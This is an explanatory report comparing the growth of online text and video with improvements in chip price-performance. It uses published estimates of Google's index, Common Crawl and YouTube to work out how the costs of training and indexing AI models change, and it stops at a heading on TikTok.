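# Data growth versus hardware improvement as limits on training and indexing AI systems

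## What is being compared

Developers train AI systems on text, images, audio and video, much of it from the internet. Companies also run finished models over the same kinds of material to transcribe it, describe it and make it searchable. The amount of material people publish grows by g per cent a year, and the amount of computation that a dollar of chips provides grows by h per cent. The question is whether processing all the material gets cheaper or more expensive.

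If each item takes the same amount of computation, the bill changes each year by a factor of (1 + g) ÷ (1 + h), where g is the annual growth in data and h is the annual improvement in hardware, both written as fractions. The bill therefore falls whenever h is larger than g. With illustrative rates of 10 per cent for g and 50 per cent for h, the factor is 1.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.73, so the bill falls by about 27 per cent a year. After ten years at those rates, it is about one twenty-second of its original size. The formula doesn't hold for training, because developers usually make a model larger when they have more data for it, and a larger model does more computation on every item.

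### Measuring content

Adding up articles, books and videos requires a common unit, usually the token, which is the unit a model reads. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may read as "un", "believe" and "able". In English text, a token averages about four characters.

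The token count depends a little on the software that splits the text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, still preferred tokens to words or storage size. Some languages put no spaces between words, and the choice of compression can change the storage size of the same content by orders of magnitude. For images and video, researchers use text-token equivalents, the number of text tokens they judge to have as much training value as an image or a second of video.

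The stock is all the content that exists at a given time, such as every hour of video on YouTube this morning. The flow is the content people add in a period, such as the hours they upload per minute. It is often unclear whether a quoted growth rate refers to the stock or the flow. If an archive holds a trillion tokens and people add 100 billion every year, the stock grows by 10 per cent in the first year, 9.1 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the eleventh. If the flow instead grows at a steady percentage rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that rate. The g in the opening question is the growth rate of the stock.

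Content also disappears, so the stock grows by the flow of new content minus the losses. A count of uploads alone overstates that growth. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the size of Google's index had stayed roughly constant for a decade, even though people kept making new pages. One possible reason is that new pages were only replacing dead ones.

The same researchers estimated the amount of public text in two ways. They estimated the stock by multiplying the number of indexed web pages by the average text per page and the number of tokens per byte. They also used a flow method, adding up estimates of what internet users write each year. The flow method includes text that search engines cannot reach, so they treated its result as an upper bound on the indexed web.

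### Measuring computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication (Our World in Data, *Scaling up*, 2025). FLOP measure an amount of work and FLOP per second measures speed, but the two are easy to confuse in print. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

Price-performance is the speed that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. If that chip costs 25,000 dollars, its price-performance is 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides each chip's speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price in 2024 dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead calculates an average across purchases, dividing the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total amount buyers paid. A chip with very high price-performance hardly changes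 this average if few people buy it. Epoch's series uses the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and real workloads can fall well short of those.

Doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a given yearly growth rate, calculated as ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate). Growth of 50 per cent a year means doubling every 1.7 years, and growth of 10 per cent means doubling every 7.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated dashboard, can show growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or orders of magnitude per year. Growth of 50 per cent is a factor of 1.5 a year, or about 0.18 orders of magnitude. Converting figures to the same unit removes much of the apparent disagreement between sources.

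### Indexing and training

Indexing means running a model over content once to transcribe, describe, catalogue or embed it, so that people can search it. Embedding turns a document into a list of numbers that a search system can compare with others. Indexing does not change the model's parameters, the numerical values it learned earlier. Each token requires one forward pass through the model, from input to output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that this pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. The tokens a model generates also take computation, and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds them to the tokens in the prompt. Indexing with one-line labels therefore takes less computation than indexing with full transcripts.

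The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines training as a multi-stage process in which developers' software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, its main parameters, using examples. Most of the computation has usually gone into the first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. "Training on everything" means pre-training on everything. Each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation, so training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token.

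The factor of three matters less over time than the model's size. An indexing team can keep the same model for years, but a training team with more data usually wants more parameters as well, because a small model lacks the capacity to learn everything in a large dataset. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. More data then means both more tokens and more FLOP per token.

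Indexing and training also differ in how much work they repeat. Once a company has indexed the trillion-token archive, it only has to index the 100 billion tokens added each year, until it adopts a better indexing model and starts over. A developer who trains a new model from scratch processes the whole archive again.

Training and indexing also differ in timing. Indexing splits into independent pieces that any number of chips can process at any pace. A training run is one long computation on chips that must keep exchanging results, and developers want it finished in months. Epoch AI therefore examined four possible limits on the size of training runs: data, electrical power, the supply of chips, and the delays that build up when a model processes its data in sequence.

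### The cost identity

One identity covers both jobs. In words, cost = tokens × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP per dollar. In symbols, with T for tokens, f for FLOP per token and p for FLOP per dollar:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{T \times f}{p}$$

Here p is the total computation each dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar, whereas price-performance is a speed per dollar. Erben and colleagues compute the work a cluster does as the number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Dividing by the price of the chips gives p. Suppose the 25,000-dollar chip runs for 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, at a quarter of its peak speed. Each dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ × ¼ = 10¹⁸ FLOP.

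At two FLOP per parameter, f is 10¹¹ for a model with 50 billion parameters. Indexing the trillion-token archive with this model takes 10²³ FLOP and costs 100,000 dollars, ignoring the tokens it writes. Training a model of the same size for one pass (one complete run through the archive) costs three times as much, 300,000 dollars.

A year later the archive is 10 per cent larger and a dollar buys 50 per cent more computing. Indexing the whole archive from scratch now costs about 73,000 dollars. Training costs about 242,000 dollars if the developer also makes the model 10 per cent larger, because the computation grows with both the archive and the model. Indexing has become 27 per cent cheaper and training 19 per cent cheaper, and training needs a higher h to break even. All of these figures are invented for illustration.

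Estimating T takes the most steps. It requires counting the text and the hours of video, removing duplicate, low-quality and inaccessible content, and converting the rest to tokens. The model's size and the choice of job determine f, and records of chip prices and speeds give p. Better software methods also lower f, by letting a smaller model reach the same quality, while better hardware raises p. The price at fixed capability, meaning the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, reflects both effects together.

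The result is a lower bound on what developers spend, because Epoch AI's chip prices cover only the accelerator card or module, not the server, electricity, buildings or staff. Developers also pay for unsuccessful experiments. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding these when counting the computation behind a model, which makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how capable the model is, but they still add to the developer's costs.

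The identity also gives the number of tokens that a FLOP budget can process. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes calculating this for small language models by measuring the FLOP in one training step, then dividing the total budget by that number to get the number of steps and tokens.

### Enough money and enough data

A job is affordable if its cost fits the budget, and there is enough data if the usable stock covers the number of tokens a developer could put to good use. Indexing raises only the question of affordability, because the stock is the workload and a smaller stock means less to do. Training also uses the stock as an input, so a developer with plenty of chips can still run out of good text. USCC's glossary defines the "data wall" as the point where models stop improving much because developers have largely used up the available data or because what remains adds too little.

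The two questions also depend on different growth rates. Affordability depends on h, the growth in what one dollar buys. Sufficiency depends on the growth of the total computation in a training run, which also rises when developers spend more money, buy more chips and train for longer. Epoch's dashboard lists the two trends separately, and total computation is growing much faster. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) starts from the observation that computation for pre-training is growing faster than web text. That is a good reason to expect a shortage of data, but it is little evidence that training on all the text is getting cheaper, since much of the extra computation comes from larger budgets.

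Hoffmann and colleagues treated computation as the scarce input: they fixed a budget of FLOP and assumed that fresh tokens would never run out. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, dropped that assumption. In their formula the loss L, a measure of the model's prediction error, depends on the number of parameters N, the number of fresh tokens D, and the number of derived tokens D′, which developers make by repeating or paraphrasing the fresh ones:

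$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The factor η, which runs from 0 to 1, is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. If η stayed at 1, a developer could substitute computation for data without limit by repeating the same corpus. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that η falls as the model grows and as fresh data becomes more plentiful relative to the model's size. The total gain from derived tokens levels off as a developer adds more. They classify runs as compute-bound, data-bound or model-bound, where model-bound means that the model is too small for more data to help much.

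Kim and colleagues were more hopeful about replacing data with computation. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the standard recipe, adding training passes or parameters eventually made the models worse on unseen text. Much stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small) fixed this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match their best one. They expect this advantage to last at larger scales, whereas Qin and colleagues expect repetition to become less useful. The two teams tested different methods, so both could be right, but both extrapolate from runs far smaller than commercial ones.

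In the cost identity, T counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so a second training pass takes as much compute as the first, even when the model learns much less from it.

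## How much text is online and how fast it grows

Google's index, the list of pages its search engine can return, is the closest thing to a catalogue of the public web. Outsiders have to infer its size, and Villalobos and colleagues did so from search results as the first step in estimating how much text is online. Their figures are for 2024.

### Sampling Google's index

The method comes from *A Longitudinal Analysis of Search Engine Index Size*, by van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder. It starts with the share of pages in a reference collection that contain a particular word. Dividing the number of pages a search engine reports for that word by this share gives an estimate of the size of the engine's index. If half the pages in the collection contain "are" and the search engine reports a million pages with "are", the index holds about two million pages.

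A single word gives a poor estimate because some words are much more common in one kind of writing than another. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore averaged over 28 words, from very common ones like "and" to rare ones like "rectificació". They tested the method on collections of known size. The estimate was 1.3 per cent too low for a fresh sample from the web directory that had supplied the reference pages, but 126 per cent too high for a set of *New York Times* articles. The articles averaged 837 words, against 478 for the reference pages, and longer documents are more likely to contain any given word.

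Villalobos and colleagues used 100 words and a newer reference collection, RefinedWeb. The median of their 100 estimates was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

They took the hit counts from the service Google provides for software developers. Google's ordinary results page gives counts about half as large for the same words, so the choice between the two changes the estimate by about a factor of two. The larger counts have some outside support in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), from the government's antitrust case against Google. A government lawyer asked Pandurang Nayak, who worked on Google's search engine, whether the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." His answer hardly confirms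 the figure, but 400 billion is well inside the interval.

### From pages to tokens

For the amount of text per page, Villalobos and colleagues turned to Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that downloads samples of the web and publishes them. The average page in its archive had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. They used 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token:

$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

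That is about 440 trillion tokens. Their published median is 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The gap probably arises because they drew random values for each input from a distribution and took the median of the results, instead of multiplying three middle values. Their interval for bytes per token runs from 2 to 5, and a distribution over that range can easily centre below 4. A value of 3.4 would give 510 trillion.

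The gap is small compared with the width of the interval, whose upper bound is 16 times its lower bound. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the page count. With 1,200 billion pages, the same calculation gives 2,100 trillion tokens.

The 7,000 bytes per page cover only the text a person could read. A page's file also contains layout code and scripts, and counting those as text greatly inflates the total. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages and 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), or 185,000 bytes per page. At four bytes per token, all of that content would come to 99 trillion tokens for one crawl, while the text alone comes to about 3.7 trillion.

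The same release allows a rough check on the 7,000 figure. Its files of extracted text total 5.84 tebibytes compressed, or 3,000 bytes per page. If compression shrinks text to between a third and a half of its original length, the average page has 6,000 to 9,000 bytes of text.

Language could bias the result more seriously. About 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one observatory of linguistic diversity estimates that English makes up around 20 per cent of the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if the lower figure is right, their estimate could be too small by a factor of 2.25.

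### What the other estimates count

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated several other bodies of text, some of which overlap.

| Body of text | What it includes | Trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Distinct pages in one public archive, including pages that have since vanished | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | Pages in Google's index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Closed platforms | Posts and comments, mostly behind a login | 760 | none given |
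| Messaging apps | Private messages | over 1,000 | none given |
| Whole web | Text that internet users have uploaded since the web began, public or not | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

The Common Crawl figure comes from applying the same conversion to 75 billion distinct web addresses. Common Crawl also advertises more than 250 billion pages, which happens to match the estimate for Google's index, but those are captures, and the crawler captures many pages repeatedly. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, gave the totals at the time as 240 billion captures and 70 billion unique addresses. Multiplying captures by 7,000 bytes would more than triple the estimate of the archive's size.

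The whole-web figure comes from the flow method. Villalobos and colleagues used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, scaled the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. They calculated the number of users by multiplying world population by an S-shaped curve for the share of people online, which passed 50 per cent in 2016. The total includes text that has since been deleted, which is another reason to treat it as an upper bound.

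### Private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms by extrapolating from individual sites. Facebook has about three billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month. Assuming 60 tokens for a post and 26 for a comment, they put its output at 10 trillion tokens a year, though those inputs give about 7 trillion, and its stock at 100 trillion. They then divided the stock by Facebook's 3.6 per cent share of web traffic, which gave 3,000 trillion tokens for all such platforms.

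The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion starting from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit. The 760 trillion in the table is the geometric mean of the four estimates. These differ by up to a factor of 20, which suggests that a site's share of traffic is a poor guide to its share of text. The researchers expect the mean to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

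The messaging estimate is too low because of a conversion error. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year. But by their own rule a token is about 0.8 words, so 5.66 words make about 7 tokens. The corrected flow is about 260 trillion tokens a year, which raises the estimated stock in proportion, to more than 1,500 trillion.

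Email may contain more text than all other online sources. People and companies send over 300 billion emails a day. If a tenth of them are unique and those average 50 words, they contain about 625 trillion tokens a year. Villalobos and colleagues compare this number with the stock of text on closed platforms, although it counts only one year of email. Ten years of email would come to more than 6,000 trillion tokens, about twice their figure for the whole web, so that figure must leave out most email. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to it.

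Villalobos and colleagues consider private text unlikely to reach training datasets at scale, because of legal obstacles and because it is scattered among companies with competing interests. Those reasons apply to a developer trying to collect all of it in one dataset. A mail provider that wants to make its customers' messages searchable already has them, so private text can be a large part of an indexing job even where none of it is used for training.

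### Why growth is harder to measure than size

An estimate of how much text is online can be useful even if it is wrong by a factor of two. An error that large matters more for a growth rate, which is calculated from two such estimates, because doubling takes more than ten years at 5 per cent a year.

Comparisons between estimates made with different methods are especially unreliable. An earlier study put the indexed web at 11.5 billion pages in January 2005. Compared with 250 billion in 2024, that implies growth of about 18 per cent a year. But van den Bosch and colleagues used a single method every day from March 2006 to January 2015 and found large swings in their estimates, with no steady rise. They concluded that changes to the search engines' systems could explain much, and perhaps all, of the variation.

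That flat decade is the main evidence for slow growth. Villalobos and colleagues offer three explanations for it. New pages may be replacing dead ones, Google may keep its index within a fixed size for reasons of cost or engineering, or the method may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. Nayak's testimony fits the idea of a fixed size. Nayak told the court that the index had shrunk for a time, and that Google could fit better pages into an index of the same size by removing junk. If so, the size of the index depends partly on Google's budget, and its lack of growth is weak evidence about how much people publish.

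Counts of known web addresses have grown much faster, but they are a poor measure of how much text is online. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* (2016) reported that Google's count had risen from 30 trillion in 2013 to 130 trillion, or nearly 50 per cent a year. That count included addresses Google had found but not indexed. When Google announced its first trillion in 2008, it said many were automatically generated copies, according to ITPro's *Google says the web hits a trillion pages*.

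Internet traffic grew by 24 per cent in 2016, but Villalobos and colleagues use that rate only as an upper bound on the growth of online content, because traffic mostly measures consumption. A video that a million people watch adds a million viewings to traffic but only one video to the stock of content. Estimates of all the data in the world have a similar fault. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate of 33 billion terabytes a year, which includes copies and every kind of file. That much plain text would be 16 million times the size of the indexed web.

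At the lower end, they note that the number of internet users grows by 2 to 4 per cent a year. They also use studies of link rot, which find that 2 to 16 per cent of web links stop working each year. If the index stays the same size while pages die at such rates, people must be creating new pages at perhaps 10 per cent a year. Growth much above that would require each user to write more every year, but the number of tweets per user has been roughly constant. They settle on a range of 0 to 10 per cent.

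The range is reasonable, but the argument for it confuses creation with growth. If new pages add 10 per cent to the stock and link rot removes 10 per cent, the stock does not grow. An archive that keeps copies of dead pages, such as one held by a developer who saved last year's crawl, would grow by 10 per cent.

The stock of text can also grow by 10 per cent a year when each user writes a constant amount. The whole-web model assumes constant writing per user, and dividing its 2024 flow of new text by the stock gives almost 10 per cent, whether one uses the low ends of the two ranges or the high ends. Most of the world came online recently, so each year's writing is still large compared with everything written before. As the stock builds up, its growth rate will fall towards that of the number of users.

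An estimate of zero growth is probably too low even for the live web, because the text on an average page grew by 2 to 4 per cent a year between 2013 and 2021. The number of pages would have to shrink to offset that.

Link rot may also be faster than 16 per cent. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, compared 15 crawls of German university websites made between 2013 and 2021. They measured the share of addresses in one crawl that turned up again in another, and fitted

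$$\text{share} = c \times \alpha^{t}$$

where t is the number of years between the crawls, c is the fraction of the reachable pages that one crawl captures, and α is the fraction of addresses that survive a year. They found c to be 0.46 and α to be 0.73. So 27 per cent of addresses disappeared each year, and half were gone after 2.2 years.

The German figure may differ from those in the link-rot studies partly because they tracked different pages. Several of the link-rot studies followed links that journals or newspapers had cited, and people probably take better care of such pages. The German figure also counts a page as lost when its text moves to a new address, so it is best read as an upper limit on the loss of text. If it were typical of the whole web, people would have to replace more than a quarter of all pages each year to keep the number steady.

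### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Each Common Crawl release is a sample of the web, so a smaller release does not necessarily mean that the web has shrunk. Common Crawl captured 2.74 billion pages in April 2025 and, according to its *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 2.19 billion a year later, a fall of 20 per cent. Common Crawl attributes changes in crawl size to the supply of starting addresses, the schedule for revisiting pages and technical problems.

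Successive crawls also overlap heavily. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) modelled the crawls from 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from a changing population of websites. In the best-fitting model, about 40 per cent of the sites formed a permanent core that every crawl captures, while the rest came and went. Adding up monthly crawls would therefore count the core again each time.

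The number of addresses that no earlier crawl had visited is a better measure of growth. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports 763 million of them, and *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 479 million. Eight releases between July 2025 and August 2026 average about 660 million. If every monthly crawl since early 2024 has added about that many, the archive has grown from 75 billion distinct addresses to somewhat over 90 billion, or from 130 trillion tokens to about 160 trillion.

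The archive never deletes anything and is growing by 8 or 9 per cent a year. This rate probably overestimates the growth of text, since some of the new addresses lead to old content and others to machine-written pages. Crawls also add fewer new addresses than they did in mid-2020, when Common Crawl found 1.2 billion in a single crawl.

The size of the average captured page rose from about 102,000 bytes in that 2020 crawl to 185,000 in August 2026. Some of the increase is an artefact, because in March 2025 Common Crawl raised the size at which it cuts off long pages from one mebibyte to five (Common Crawl, 2026). The extracted text shows no such jump, at about 3,100 compressed bytes per page in October 2025 (Common Crawl, *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) and slightly less in August 2026.

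Google's index has become harder to measure from outside. *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (de Kunder, 2025) published a daily estimate based on word counts until 15 January 2025, when Google began to block the automated searches it relied on. The last figure was at least 3.98 billion pages, about a sixtieth of the 250 billion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated with a similar method. The public web must be much larger than 3.98 billion pages, because Common Crawl alone has collected tens of billions of distinct addresses.

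None of this changes the central estimate much. Common Crawl's growth fits the upper half of the 0 to 10 per cent range, and its new total is still within the 2024 interval. Two years of growth at 5 per cent a year would take the indexed web from 510 trillion tokens to about 560 trillion, and at 10 per cent to about 620 trillion.

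## How much video is online and how fast it grows

No index covers the world's video the way Google's index covers web pages, so researchers have to estimate the size of each big platform separately. YouTube is the best documented. A video collection can be measured by the number of videos or by their total running time. Running time matters more for estimating computation, because a model does some work for every second of video it processes.

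### Hours uploaded per minute

For years YouTube described its growth in hours of video uploaded per minute. One hour of video per minute is 60 hours of video per hour, so a rate of r hours per minute adds 60r years of footage every year.

In May 2011 YouTube announced on its blog that users were uploading more than 48 hours of video a minute, double the rate of a year earlier. It reported 72 hours in May 2012. The next official figure was 100, on a statistics page last updated in March 2013. The 300-hour figure came from ReelSEO, a video marketing site, and was confirmed by a Google spokesperson (Brouwer, *YouTube Now Sees 300 Hours Of Video Uploaded Every Minute*). Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, announced 400 hours in a conference speech on 23 July 2015 (Tubefilter, *YouTube Now Gets Over 400 Hours Of Content Uploaded Every Minute*, 2015). YouTube told journalists in May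 2019 that the rate had passed 500 (Hale, *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube*), and Wojcicki repeated that number nine months later in *YouTube at 15* (2020).

| Date | Hours uploaded per minute | Origin of the figure | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 48 | Company blog | |
| May 2012 | 72 | Company blog | 50% |
| December 2014 | 300 | Trade site, confirmed by Google | about 75% |
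| July 2015 | 400 | Chief executive's speech | about 60% |
| May 2019 | 500 | Company press events | 6% |

These are round numbers, and most of them are thresholds ("more than 400"), so growth rates calculated between two nearby dates are unreliable. Rounding can't explain the slowdown after 2015, though. If the true rate was exactly 400 in July 2015 and as high as 599 in May 2019, growth still averaged only 11 per cent a year. Hale dates the 300-hour figure to 2013 and credits a different firm. If that were right, growth would have been faster before 2013 and the slowdown would have started earlier.

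The 500-hour figure is more than seven years old. In 2026 YouTube's press page listed the number of videos uploaded per day but not the number of hours.

In the first week of 2019, Pew Research Center tracked 43,770 YouTube channels with at least 250,000 subscribers each. They posted 243,254 videos with a total running time of 48,486 hours. At 500 hours a minute, users of the whole site would have uploaded about five million hours that week, so these popular channels contributed roughly 1 per cent. An estimate of YouTube's size based only on popular channels would therefore miss nearly all of it.

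### Counting videos by guessing addresses

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst got around this problem by guessing web addresses at random. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, explains the method. Every video's address ends in 11 characters. Each of the first ten can take 64 values and the last can take only 16, so the number of possible addresses is

$$64^{10} \times 16 = 2^{64} \approx 1.84 \times 10^{19}$$

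A program tries addresses at random and records the share that lead to a video. Multiplying that share by the number of possible addresses gives the number of videos. Zuckerman compares this to dialling random phone numbers. If an area code has ten million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 numbers are in use.

With 13 billion videos on YouTube, a random address would work about once in 1.4 billion tries. Zuckerman's team could test about 32,000 addresses with each query, using shortcuts such as the fact that YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization. Roughly one query in 50,000 then found a video. Dividing the 1.84 × 10¹⁹ possible addresses by 32,000 × 50,000 gives 11.5 billion videos, a little below the 13.325 billion that Zuckerman published in December 2023. The one-in-50,000 rate is rounded, and it may come from the team's earlier sample, when YouTube had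 fewer videos.

That first sample had just over 10,000 videos, which keeps the sampling error to about 1 per cent. The larger uncertainty comes from searches missing private videos and unlisted ones, which people can watch only if they have the link. The team's counts therefore include only public videos.

The team now uses a method that another group proposed in 2011, which cuts the time needed for a sample from several months to a few hours. YouTube's search engine treats a hyphen in a video's address as a break between two words, so a search for a random string of characters followed by a hyphen returns up to 20 videos whose addresses start that way. The team compared the resulting samples with those from pure guessing and found them similar enough to treat as random.

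*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a first random sample to estimate that YouTube had about 10 billion videos at the end of 2022. *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube* (McGrady, 2024) gave the figure in its title early in 2024, and *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) put the total at nearly 15 billion by June 2024. An increase from 10 to 15 billion in a year and a half is growth of 31 per cent a year, though some of it may come from the change of method. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023), a post by the same team, gives 10 billion from the original method and "probably more than 13 billion" from a slightly different one.

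A single sample also lets researchers estimate growth, because every video has an upload date. Zuckerman estimated that users posted over 4 billion of the 13.3 billion videos in 2023. Dividing 4 billion by the 9.3 billion older videos gives growth of 43 per cent in a year. That is probably too high, because videos that uploaders deleted before the team took its sample are missing from the 9.3 billion.

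Newer counts by this method are hard to get. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that YouTube increasingly slows down or blocks automated queries. They attribute this partly to companies that copy videos in bulk to train AI models.

### Omdia's total for December 2025

The most recent total comes from Omdia, a market research firm. It estimated that in December 2025 there were 29 billion videos with a combined running time of 280,000 years, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). In its public summary, Omdia describes its method only as an "innovative sampling methodology", and the full report is for subscribers, but the figures can still be compared with other measurements.

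The 280,000 years of video come to about 2.45 billion hours. Divided among 29 billion videos, that gives a mean length of 305 seconds, or about five minutes. In random samples that McGrady and colleagues drew in 2023 and early 2024, the mean was 635 seconds for videos in English, 619 in Russian, 591 in Spanish and 196 in Hindi. Videos have been getting shorter since, so five minutes for the whole site is believable.

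The upload rates give a second check on the running time. If the rate rose in a straight line between the announcements and then stayed at 500 hours a minute from May 2019 to the end of 2025, users would have uploaded about 340,000 years of footage since May 2011. That is 60,000 more than Omdia found. Some gap in this direction is expected, because uploaders delete videos or make them private, and YouTube takes some down. Wojcicki wrote that YouTube removed more than 8.7 million videos in one quarter of 2019, probably around 2 per cent of what users uploaded that quarter. A steady loss of 3 to 4 per cent of footage a year would account for the whole gap.

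Villalobos and colleagues made a cruder version of this calculation in 2022. They assumed the stock equaled ten years of uploads at 500 hours a minute, which comes to about 10 trillion seconds, close to Omdia's 8.8 trillion.

Counts of videos are harder to reconcile. In April 2025 YouTube announced that users had uploaded over 20 billion videos and were adding over 20 million a day. Starting from exactly 20 billion and adding exactly 20 million a day, the total would have reached about 25 billion by the end of December, 4 billion short of Omdia's count. But YouTube published the figures to mark its twentieth birthday and may have chosen "over 20 billion" to suit the occasion.

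Another Omdia statistic appears in garbled form in Cyprus Mail, which says users uploaded 25 per cent of all 2025 videos in the first ten months of the year. That would leave three quarters for November and December. Omdia probably meant that 25 per cent of all YouTube videos date from those ten months. A quarter of 29 billion is 7.25 billion, or about 24 million a day, which is consistent with YouTube's figure of "over 20 million".

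At an upload rate of 500 hours a minute, users add 30,000 years of footage annually, or about 11 per cent of the 280,000-year stock. If 3 to 4 per cent of existing footage disappears each year, the stock grows by about 7 per cent. The 11 and 7 per cent figures both assume that the old upload rate still holds.

### Why counting videos overstates growth

If the likely reading of Omdia's statistic is right, the number of videos on YouTube grew by more than 40 per cent in 2025. The workload grew several times more slowly because most of the new videos are very short. Omdia found that over 90 per cent of new uploads are Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes.

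In McGrady and colleagues' samples, the median English video was 119 seconds long, but the median for those uploaded in 2023 was only 31 seconds. The mean fell proportionally much less, from 635 seconds to 460, because a small number of long videos supply most of the running time. Hindi videos were shorter and newer, with more than half uploaded in 2023 alone. The researchers suspect that India's 2020 ban on TikTok sent many makers of short videos to YouTube.

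YouTube's 20 million videos a day can therefore stand for very different amounts of footage, depending on the mean length:

| Mean length of a new video | Hours uploaded per minute | Years of footage added per year | Share of the 280,000-year stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 116 | 6,900 | 2.5% |
| 1 minute | 231 | 14,000 | 5% |
| 2 minutes 10 seconds | 500 | 30,000 | 11% |
| 5 minutes | 1,157 | 69,000 | 25% |

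The last row uses the mean video length for the whole site, which is almost certainly too high for new videos because it includes the long ones people uploaded before Shorts existed. At that length, uploads would have more than doubled since 2019, to nearly 1,200 hours a minute.

A better guess comes from treating Shorts and longer videos separately. About a quarter of the English videos that McGrady and colleagues sampled were Shorts. If those averaged 30 seconds, the other videos must have averaged about 14 minutes to produce the overall mean of 635 seconds. Suppose these lengths still apply, and that 90 per cent of new uploads are Shorts. The mean new video then lasts

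$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 840 = 111 \text{ seconds}$$

Uploads of 20 million videos a day amount to about 430 hours of video a minute, and 24 million a day amount to about 510. The old figure of 500 hours a minute may therefore still be roughly right, even though the number of videos has risen sharply.

Long videos make up 84 of those 111 seconds, so the result depends heavily on their share of uploads. If Shorts were 95 per cent of uploads instead of 90, the rate at 20 million uploads a day would fall to about 270 hours a minute. If Shorts stayed at 90 per cent but averaged a minute each, and users uploaded 24 million videos a day, the rate would be about 640 hours a minute. These rates would add between 6 and 14 per cent to the stock each year, before deletions.

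The 2023 data allow a separate test. If the four billion videos uploaded that year had averaged 145 seconds, the mean for Hindi videos, uploads would have come to about 300 hours a minute. At the English mean of 460 seconds, they would have come to about 970. YouTube has many videos in both languages, so the true mean was somewhere in between, and 500 hours a minute is well within the range. A rate of 700 would fit too, so some growth since 2019 is possible.

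AI-generated clips also add far more to the number of videos than to the hours of footage. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which models the environmental costs of video generation, estimates that people will generate about 7.2 billion clips from text prompts in 2026, with a range of 6.3 to 8.8 billion. That is nearly as many as the 7.3 billion videos in a year at 20 million a day. But if each clip lasts ten seconds, they total about 2,300 years of footage, less than 1 per cent of what YouTube already holds, and many will never be published.

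### TikTok and other platforms

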